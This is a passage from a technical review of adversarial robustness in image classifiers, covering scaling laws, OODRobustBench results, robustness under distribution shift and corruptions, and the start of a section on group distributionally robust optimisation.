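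With d = 10,000 features and σ = 6, each weight is mostly noise after a single training example. The noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up the features, so the classifier is right on about 99.7% of new examples. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.5 pushes every feature against the sign of its weight, so the changes add up instead of cancelling and lower the score for the correct class by half the sum of the absolute weights. Noisy weights make that sum large. The score falls from about 10,000 to −14,000, and the classifier gets nearly everything wrong. After 25 examples, the noise in the weights is a fifth as large. The same attack then lowers the score only to about 3,600, and the classifier is still right more than 99.9% of the time.

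One example is enough for accuracy if σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4). The number of examples needed for robustness to changes of size ε grows roughly as ε²√d, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can reduce that number by more than a logarithmic factor. A classifier that is both accurate and robust exists in their problem, and finding it only requires enough data. In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, accuracy and robustness conflict however much data there is.

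CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so researchers added more, first unlabelled photographs and then images made by generators. A diffusion model, one type of generator, learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps, and it can produce as many images as the developer wants. By 2023 the leading training methods for CIFAR-10 used up to 50 million generated images.

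### The 2024 scaling study

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on network size and the number and quality of training images. They trained eight residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and with rare exceptions used each image only once per network. Training used the TRADES loss with ten attack steps per image, so each update took about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

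They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match. They varied it mostly by changing the number of denoising steps. One generator had an FID of 35.54 with five steps and 1.82 with twenty.

Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With their quality terms written out, it is

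$$L(N,D,\mathrm{FID})=\frac{A}{N^{p}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{r}}{D^{q}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{s}$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from having too few images, and its size can depend on their quality. The third is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and images. It rises with FID, so beyond some point more images of the same quality do not help.

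The researchers fitted A, B, E, p and q to 40 runs on their best images, and r and s to runs on three other sets. The formula then accurately predicted the losses on two sets they had left out of the fit. The formula worked badly when they included the images with an FID of 35.54, but a more complex formula that also covered those images led to similar conclusions.

The fit showed that the previous leading recipe used too large a network and too few images. With the same compute, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network with 267 million. With more compute, a larger network trained on 500 million images, with one real image for every seven generated, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

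Further scaling looks much less promising. For images with an FID of 1.76, the formula gives a minimum loss of 0.56. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would reach 0.61, leaving little to gain from larger networks or more images. Perfect images would lower the minimum to 0.48. Even then, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The best network had used a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude cannot give a reliable date or budget, but the estimate would have to be too high by a very large factor for scaling to be practical.

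### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The plateau at 90% could come from a flaw in the formula, or it could mean that some attacked images have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that also takes images as input, classified the attacked versions.

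The three people were right on about 64% of these images on average. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 images the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted plateau and is the basis for the estimate that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their label.

A stricter count gives a smaller number, 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. For this count, the researchers accepted an image as valid if two of the four raters named the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had created something that looked like a different animal or vehicle. The others showed nothing clearly recognisable. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%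 and the human estimate to 96.46%.

Three raters from one team are a small sample, and they also misclassified some of the clean versions, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. But the study shows that a change of 8/255 per pixel, which researchers usually describe as imperceptible, can alter what a person sees in a 32 × 32 pixel image. To score 100% on this benchmark, a network would have to assign labels that most people would consider wrong.

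### Two other measurements of scale

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with different sizes, losses, numbers of attack steps and amounts of data. They grouped the runs by compute, took the best robust accuracy in each group, and found that it grew as compute to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise a network's robust accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute.

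If this trend continued, going from 73.7% to 90% would take roughly 500 million times as much compute, close to the increase Bartoldson and colleagues predicted. The match is partly luck, because rounding the exponent to 0.01 can cause an enormous error when the trend is extended this far. Debenedetti and colleagues also used at most one million generated images, so they did not increase the data in proportion to network size, which may explain some of the slow growth. Generated data was still among the three factors that best predicted robustness, along with the choice of loss and the number of parameters.

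Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied scale without adversarial training in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 existing image models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on ImageNet pictures altered in six ways, including overlaid geometric patterns, corruptions and changes in artistic style. The alterations were often plainly visible, and the attacker knew nothing about the model's weights. They measured the share of correctly classified images that the model got wrong after the change.

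That share fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. Across the full 18,000-fold range of training set sizes, the fitted line falls from about 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a fall of 13.4 points. The models with more data also tended to be larger (the correlation was 0.59), so neither slope isolates the effect of data or model size. DINOv2, a family of models trained without labels on a carefully selected image collection, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. The SigLIP models nearly matched it but used about 155 times as much data.

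The three studies cover different attacks and different kinds of training, so their percentages are not comparable. They agree that robustness improves with scale and that each further gain requires many times more data or compute than the last. The 2024 and 2025 studies also agree that better images can improve robustness more than a much larger number of worse ones. They differ on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Zimmerli and colleagues found a stronger link between robustness and model size, but Bartoldson and colleagues, who could vary the two independently, concluded that both should grow at about the same rate when the images are good.

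### The best results by late 2026

Progress on the main benchmark has been slow since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones in July 2026, and the newest of the 186 was from 2024. The top models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet all came from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). It added a step before each activation function in the previous record holders, including the 73.71% network, rather than training new networks.

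This step uses the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel over the training set. If a feature's value is within a set fraction of the standard deviation from the mean, the step replaces it with the mean. Otherwise, it leaves the value unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

| Dataset | Change allowed per pixel | Previous best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with MeanSparse | Clean accuracy with MeanSparse | Best ordinary model, clean |
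|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The last two columns overstate how much clean accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models also have different architectures and were often trained on more data. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

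The robust accuracy that developers report for their own defence can be far too high. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that the defence's randomness and its ensemble of predictions both masked its gradients. Attacks adapted to the defence cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

### How much of image space counts as a cat

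Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric reason why adversarial examples are so hard to eliminate. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with random noise and change the pixels to raise the probability of, say, "cat" until it passes 0.9.

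They then estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in. One of their measures is the participation ratio:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ_j is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the variance is equal along k directions and zero along all others, the ratio is k.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a set of images varies in, is about 10 for photographs of a single class. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20. For the images an ordinary network assigns to a class such as "cat", the participation ratio is about 3,060, so they vary in nearly every possible direction, and most look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because the number of possible images grows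 exponentially with the number of directions. If each direction had only two settings, 20 directions would allow about a million images and 3,060 would allow more than 10⁹⁰⁰.

A set that extends in almost every direction is close to almost every point. In a simplified model, the researchers replace the manifold with a randomly placed ellipsoid of dimension d in a space of dimension D. If the ellipsoid is large enough, it contains a point that matches a random image along the d directions it spans, so only the remaining D − d directions separate them. Each of these adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance. For D = 3,072, the expected squared distance is about 500 when d is small and about 50 when d is close to D, where it comes only from the ellipsoid's limited size. On this account, a small change can make the network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat because the network's cat region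 passes very near the photograph.

If the argument is right, robust networks should have manifolds of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, none of which had been trained to lower the dimension. The manifolds of the more robust networks were also further from random images. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios, a measure of dimension, between about 1,400 and 3,000, and its samples were unrecognisable. The ratios averaged about 250 in the most robust networks. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

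This is a correlation, so lower dimension could be a by-product of robustness instead of its cause. The comparison is also generous to people, who would recognise a cat through faint noise and so accept many more images than the photographs in a dataset. A further test on CLIP is harder to interpret because the researchers counted an image as a confident match only if its similarity to the description was at least 0.6. Natural photographs typically score about 0.3, so the set they measured leaves out ordinary pictures of the class. Still, the gap between 250 and 10 fits the scaling results, in which even the networks that used the most data and compute remain far from human perception.

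### Robust models and human categories

If robustness brought networks closer to human perception, the most robust networks should agree with people about unfamiliar images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (November 2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies between 42% and 62%. For each pair of classifiers, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two models confidently placed in different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a share of the 1,008 pictures, so that each picture received ten judgements.

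On pictures designed to make two models disagree, each model matched the human choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed.

The average over the four models had to be at chance (50%), because the two models being compared always disagreed and every human answer matched exactly one of them. An individual model could still have stood out. In a simulation, a model that shared human category boundaries scored about 86%, and none of the four came near that.

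Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer measure of the gap. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these models, higher robust accuracy did not go with closer agreement, which suggests that a few more points on RobustBench would not make a model's categories more like people's. This is consistent with the trend that Salvatore and colleagues found, because their trend runs from networks with no robustness to the best available, while Reznik and colleagues compared only highly ranked ones.

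Reznik and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the training objective. Adversarial training requires stable answers within ε of the training images, but it does not directly constrain where the boundary between two classes should lie further away.

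## Robust image models under unseen shifts and attacks: a test of 706 models

Adversarial training protects a model against small changes to its training images, and there is a mathematical reason to hope that it also helps with distribution shift. An attack that slightly alters every training image produces a slightly different dataset. A model that withstands the worst such attack therefore does well on every dataset these attacks could produce.

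Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) generalises this idea. It minimises the average loss on the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. For adversarial training, the relevant distance is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Imagine moving the examples of a dataset P until they match a dataset Q, following a plan γ that pairs each starting point x with an end point x′. The distance is the longest single move in the plan that keeps this move as short as possible:

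$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \sup_{(x,x')\in\gamma}\|x-x'\|$$

A lemma in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), which goes back to work by Staib and Jegelka, connects the two kinds of training:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)=\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

The left side is the objective that Mądry and colleagues minimised. The right side is the average loss on the worst distribution Q within ε of the training data P̂. The two sides are equal because the limit applies to each example separately, so the worst Q moves every training image to its own worst point. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) contains a similar result. In *Adversarial flows* (2024), the distance is infinite if any label changes, which makes explicit that the attacker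 may alter only the images.

Few real shifts lie within the distance ε = 8/255. Fog or heavy blur changes many pixels by much more. Even a new image from the training source, such as another photograph of a dog, usually differs from every training image by more than 8/255 in some pixels, so it also lies outside this distance.

A change in the mix of subgroups can lie far outside as well. Suppose 1% of the examples have to move a distance of 10 and the rest stay where they are. W∞ is the longest move, 10, while the more common 2-Wasserstein distance, the square root of the average squared move, is only 1. If adversarial training helps with shifts like these, it must do so through the features the model learns, and only experiments can show whether it helps.

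### How OODRobustBench scores a model

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, ran about 60,700 adversarial evaluations on 706 robust models. They took 187 of the models from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves. Most of the models were trained to resist one of three types of attack: changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, changes of up to 4/255 per pixel on ImageNet, or changes to CIFAR-10 images with a total Euclidean (ℓ2) length of up to 0.5.

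The tests separate two kinds of shift. In a dataset shift, the images are new but the attack is the one from training. The 23 dataset shifts are four natural variants of CIFAR-10, four of ImageNet (ImageNet-V2, -A, -R and ObjectNet), and 15 corruptions. The researchers tested each model on the four natural variants of its own dataset and on every corruption at five strengths, which makes 79 test sets. AutoAttack would have been too slow for so many, so they used MM5, an attack that gives similar results about 32 times faster.

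In a threat shift, the images come from the original test set but the attack is new. Two of the six unseen attacks still limit the size of the pixel changes, but one uses a larger limit than in training and the other measures size differently. PPGD and LPA limit how much an image's features inside a neural network change, as a rough measure of what people notice. ReColor shifts colours, and StAdv distorts the image by moving pixels.

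The final score is an average of averages:

$$R_{\text{dataset}}=\tfrac12\big(R_{\text{natural}}+R_{\text{corruption}}\big),\qquad R_{\text{OOD}}=\tfrac12\big(R_{\text{dataset}}+R_{\text{threat}}\big)$$

Each R on the right is the mean robust accuracy over the tests of that kind, so one unseen attack counts for a twelfth of the final score, one natural dataset for a sixteenth and one type of corruption for a sixtieth. A model that does unusually well against a few unseen attacks can therefore rise a long way in the ranking.

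### From first place and from seventieth

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in-distribution was the 267-million-parameter residual network, trained on generated images, that a model from the 2024 scaling study later surpassed. It correctly classified 93.2% of clean test images and 70.7% of attacked ones. On the shifted datasets, these figures fell to 76.0% and 44.4%.

Part of the fall in robust accuracy comes from harder images, which the model gets wrong even without an attack. Robust accuracy was 76% of clean accuracy in-distribution. If that ratio had held on the shifted datasets, robust accuracy there would have been about 58%, so harder images account for only about half of the fall. The other half comes from the model's weaker resistance to a familiar attack on unfamiliar images. The model scored 35.8% against the six unseen attacks, and its overall OOD score was 40.1%.

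| CIFAR-10 model | In-distribution | Dataset shift | Unseen attacks | OOD score | Rank, in-distribution → OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, generated images | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 40.1% | 1 → 2 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 45.0% | 2 → 1 |
| HAT | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 32.6% | 22 → 57 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 39.3% | 70 → 3 |
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% | 29.1% | 76 → 99 |

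Hypersphere embedding rose from 70th to third, entirely because of the unseen attacks. This method scales the image features and the class weights to a fixed length, so that only the angle between them determines the class. Under dataset shift it scored 12 points lower than the large network, so it is a poor choice for someone who expects new images and a familiar attack. Changing the scale of the class scores can weaken some attacks, so an attack designed for this method might lower its score.

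HAT, a variant of adversarial training designed to lose less clean accuracy, fell from 22nd to 57th because of image noise. Its robust accuracy dropped by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9 points for all models. Li and colleagues did not find out why its drop was so large. RobustBench could not have revealed the problem because it tests models only on in-distribution data.

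### The linear trend and its ceiling

OOD robustness was much lower than in-distribution robustness in all three groups. The table gives the average fall, in percentage points, and a predicted ceiling.

| Training | Fall under dataset shift | Fall under unseen attacks | Ceiling, dataset shift | Ceiling, unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 71% | 35% |
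| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 27 | 22 | 43% | 52% |

The fall of 42 points is partly due to attacks much stronger than those used in training. One of the unseen attacks can change every pixel by 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, that change can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, over three times the limit used in training.

The more robust models lost more points out of distribution. The first-ranked CIFAR-10 model's OOD score was about 30 points below its in-distribution score, while the gap for a model from the bottom of the ranking was 18 points. Li and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns. But both models kept a similar share of their in-distribution robustness, between 56% and 58%.

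For most dataset shifts, a straight line predicts a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness from its in-distribution robustness, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) above 0.9. According to the OODRobustBench website, this was not obvious in advance. Researchers knew that OOD accuracy follows in-distribution accuracy, but accuracy and robustness often move in opposite directions, so they could not assume that robustness would show the same trend.

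The line fits less well for some shifts, including ImageNet-A, fog, contrast and noise. Among unseen attacks, it works for ReColor and for those that limit pixel changes in another way. For CIFAR-10 models trained with a per-pixel limit, R² is close to zero on LPA and StAdv, so better resistance to small pixel changes barely predicts resistance to distortions of shape.

The ceilings come from extending each line to a model with perfect in-distribution robustness:

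$$\text{ceiling}=\text{slope}\times100+\text{intercept}$$

On ImageNet, a model that withstood every attack on ordinary test images would correctly classify only 43% of attacked images under dataset shift. Under some individual shifts, robustness rises very little as in-distribution robustness improves. In fog, for example, ten more points of in-distribution robustness add about one point.

These ceilings extend the trend far beyond the data, because no ImageNet model is close to perfect robustness. They also apply only to existing methods. They may still be too high, because they assume perfect in-distribution robustness. The 2024 scaling study estimated that about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels, so 100% in-distribution robustness is out of reach on that dataset.

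### Methods that beat the trend

To find methods that score above the line, Li and colleagues adapted effective robustness, replacing both of its accuracies with robust accuracies. Three training methods were well above the line under unseen attacks. Hypersphere embedding gained 16.2 points, MMA 10.7 and adaptive smoothing 9.4. MMA trains the model to place its decision boundary as far as possible from each image, instead of using the same ε for every image. Adaptive smoothing combines an accurate classifier with a robust one.

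A fourth method, variation regularisation, performed above the trend under both kinds of shift. It adds a penalty when different attacks on the same image produce different internal features. With a small residual network, it raised average robust accuracy against unseen attacks from 27.9% to 31.0%. Under dataset shift, the gain was only 1.2 points, from 30.2% to 31.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 83.4% to 72.9%, a drop much larger than either gain.

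Extra training data and newer architectures also helped. Vision transformers were furthest above the line among the architectures tested. Larger models were more robust under both kinds of shift, but against unseen attacks they fell further below the line, because size improved in-distribution robustness much more than OOD robustness.

### Accuracy on natural shifts when nobody attacks

All the scores above measure accuracy under attack. Most developers who worry about distribution shift want to know instead whether adversarial training improves accuracy on new images that nobody has tampered with, and most evidence suggests it does not.

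Of the natural tests, those using video were the most favourable to adversarially trained models. Taori and colleagues took one frame from each video and scored each model on whichever of the about 20 surrounding frames it handled worst. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so this is the natural shift closest to a small adversarial change. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another, so their predictions were unusually stable from frame to frame.

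But they were also less accurate to begin with. Their accuracy on the worst frames was lower than that of the same ResNet-50 network with ordinary training, by 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 points on the second. A developer who wanted the most correct answers would have done better with the ordinary network, even on the test that suits adversarial training best.

Results for larger changes in image source are no more encouraging. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 ImageNet models on seven OOD datasets, including ObjectNet, sketches and artistic renditions. For a given architecture, adversarial training lowered accuracy on most of these datasets, while pretraining on more data raised it. The adversarially trained models relied more on shape and less on texture, as people do, but this did not help them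 with real shifts.

Comparing models by the share of accuracy they keep under shift can hide this loss of accuracy, as an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the collection of Feuer and colleagues shows. Under artificial shifts it kept 65% of its ImageNet accuracy, compared with 47% for an ordinary ResNet-34. But its ImageNet accuracy was only 44%, against 73% for the ResNet-34, so it classified about 29% of the artificially shifted images correctly, while the ResNet-34 classified about 35% correctly. On natural shifts, the ResNet-50 kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the ResNet-34, 39% against 42%.

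### Corruptions and the size of the training attack

Corruptions are the main exception, and there the result depends on ε. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training with a per-pixel limit can greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures, especially with fog and low contrast. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier studies had tested published robust models without adjusting ε for this purpose. They trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 with several values of ε:

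| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| 1/255 per pixel | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| 8/255 per pixel | not given | 73.8% |
| Best ℓ2 limit | 93.6% | 83.4% |

A very small ε raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 points, but the usual 8/255 slightly lowered it. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. A model that makes more mistakes on clean images also makes more on corrupted ones, and above a certain ε these extra mistakes outweigh the benefit.

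The Wasserstein argument cannot explain the gain, because the corrupted images lie much further from the originals than 1/255 per pixel. To find the reason, Kireev and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on random noise. In an image with d pixel values, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ almost always has a Euclidean length close to σ√d. Noise training therefore covers only the surface of a sphere around each image and does not force the model to behave well inside it.

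In their experiment, a network trained only on images with noise of σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss at almost exactly that level and did worse with either more or less noise. Adversarial training, which considers the worst point in the whole ball, did not have this problem.

A simpler remedy is to keep half of the images in each batch clean, which raised the accuracy of noise training on corruptions from 80.5% to 85.0%, slightly better than adversarial training. This comparison favours noise training because noise is among the 15 corruptions. Adversarial training improved average accuracy in each of the four categories of corruption, but every method lost accuracy on fog and contrast.

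On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes and larger images, the benefit almost disappeared. The best version of adversarial training scored 48.4% on corrupted images, compared with 47.5% for ordinary training.

Training for corruptions also does little to stop a deliberate attack. Li and colleagues tested another corruption defence from the same paper by Kireev and colleagues, which limits changes in a network's features instead of changes in the image's pixels. Under dataset shift, it had 80.3% accuracy on unattacked images, compared with 76.0% for the first-ranked robust model. Its accuracy under the standard 8/255 attack was 0.1%, even on ordinary test images.

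### Training against several attacks

A model that resists only the kind of attack it was trained on can be trained on several kinds instead. The developer can minimise the average loss over the attacks, minimise the loss on whichever attack does most damage, or pick one attack at random for each training step. MSD+REx treats each attack as a domain and borrows a method from domain generalisation, penalising differences in loss between the attacks so that the model does not become good at resisting one and poor at resisting another.

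Li and colleagues compared these approaches on CIFAR-10. The first two rows of the table show results for a ResNet-18, and the others for a larger ResNet-50. Small differences between the two groups therefore mean little.

| Training | Robust, in-distribution | Robust, dataset shift | Four attacks without a pixel limit | All six new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack (PGD) | 49.4% | 30.2% | 19.1% | 27.9% |
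| MSD+REx | 43.3% | 26.2% | 19.0% | 26.1% |
| Several attacks, average loss | 39.9% | 22.4% | 25.0% | 30.5% |
| Several attacks, worst loss | 25.6% | 13.1% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| Several attacks, one at random | 22.1% | 10.5% | 12.7% | 18.8% |

MSD+REx was worse than plain PGD training in every column. Minimising the average or worst loss improved resistance to attacks without a pixel limit, but these models' training had included ReColor and StAdv, two of the four attacks. All the multi-attack models were less robust than the PGD model under dataset shift. Li and colleagues still think the combination is worth pursuing, and suggest treating groups of images, instead of attacks, as the domains.

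Deepfake detection shows a similar pattern. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested five detectors against three families of attack computed on other models. Training on more varied attacks, computed on more varied models, improved resistance to these transferred attacks. It helped little when the videos came from a different dataset, and adversarial training did harm in some of the cases with the greatest mismatch.

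Attacks of a single kind can also vary in strength. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate CIFAR-10 networks at five attack strengths (ε) and found that each did best against attacks at or near the strength it was trained on. The network trained at 1/255 had 93.1% accuracy on clean images but 20.5% against attacks of 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 had 84.1% accuracy on clean images and 43.1% against the same attacks.

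Their alternative is a single network that takes ε as an extra input. ε varies at random during training, and a small added module uses it to rescale and shift the network's internal features. The module increases the number of parameters by 4.6%. With the correct ε as input, the network reached 93.9% on clean images, close to the best result, and 45.2% at 8/255, better than the specialist.

The strength of the next attack on a deployed model is unknown. When the network was set for no attack, its accuracy at 8/255 fell to 11.7%. The safer choice is to set it for 8/255 every time, which gave 87.4% on clean images and still beat the specialist trained at that strength. The network also did better than the specialists at the untrained strengths of 5/255 to 7/255, but these lie between strengths it had trained on. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, a wide version of the network scored 21.8%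 at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialist.

### Moving the training images more efficiently

The limit in ordinary adversarial training applies to every image separately. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, replace it with a cost for changing the dataset as a whole:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda\,W_2^2(Q,\hat P)\Big\}$$

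The attacker may choose any distribution Q, but incurs a penalty of λ times the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between Q and the training data. Some images can therefore move a long way if doing so increases the loss by more than the penalty.

Searching for the worst change to each image separately can waste some of this effort. In one of the paper's examples, two points start at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and gradient steps move them to (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances add up to 36.6. Swapping the two destinations would produce the same altered dataset with a total of 28.0. The best attack always matches points to destinations in the way that gives the smallest total, so an attack that doesn't is weaker than it could be.

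Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose two remedies. Multi-start particle ascent (MPA) lets each example take over a destination found for another whenever that gives a higher loss after the cost. The second remedy trains an additional network to produce all the moves, with a structure that rules out wasteful exchanges. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for the attacks in testing, the results were:

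| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% | 87.1% | 83.1% | 81.9% |
| Standard adversarial | 90.1% | 50.3% | 80.3% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| MPA | 91.4% | 54.5% | 82.2% | 78.5% | 83.2% |
| Additional network | 91.4% | 57.7% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 82.8% |

CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newly collected test sets, used here without attacks. Both remedies did better than standard adversarial training on every test, although they took about six times as long to train. They also slightly outperformed ordinary training on corruptions, mainly on the most severe ones. A stronger and more efficient attack made adversarial training less harmful on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, but ordinary training remained 3 to 5 points ahead of the better remedy on those two sets.

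### When robustness increases reliance on shortcuts

Adversarial training may have this drawback because it can make a model depend more on a shortcut. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied linear classifiers on data with two features. The core feature always matches the label, while the spurious feature, or shortcut, matches it in most training examples but only half of the test examples.

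The result depended on the type of attack and on which feature separated the classes more clearly. Training on ℓ2 attacks generally lowered accuracy on the balanced test data. Training on attacks with the same limit for every feature could raise accuracy if the spurious correlation was moderate, but if the correlation was very strong, it helped only when the core feature was easier to learn. When the spurious feature was easier to learn, training on either kind of attack could make the model rely more on that feature.

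The hospital X-rays resemble the harmful case, because a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly but had much more trouble recognising pneumonia. It is still unclear whether the theory applies to such images. Wang and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data, because it is hard to measure how separable the features of real images are.

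## Regularisation strength and accuracy on the worst-served group

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular shortcut can group the training data by that shortcut and train for whichever group the model serves worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this works well only with much stronger regularisation than usual. They built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds from photographs onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds appear on land, so the background is spuriously correlated with the label.

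Bird type and background define four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set, so it measures in-distribution performance.

Sagawa and colleagues also used two existing datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model predicts whether hair is blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. In the smallest of the six groups, the second sentence contains such a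 word but follows from the first. This group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

### Four common regularisers

Weight decay adds the squared size of the weights to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$$

With learning rate η, each training step multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ηλ in addition to the usual update. Fitting unusual examples one by one often takes large weights, so a high λ makes this harder.

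Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted every example. Dropout sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any single output. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to, say, 0.95 and divides the rest among the other classes, which discourages extreme confidence.

Sagawa and colleagues varied weight decay and early stopping. Their MultiNLI model, the pretrained language model BERT, used dropout by default and still fitted almost all of its training data. Label smoothing would probably not prevent such a close fit either. With two classes and a target of 0.95 for the correct one, the loss cannot fall below about 0.20, but a large network can reach that minimum on every training example.

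### Group DRO

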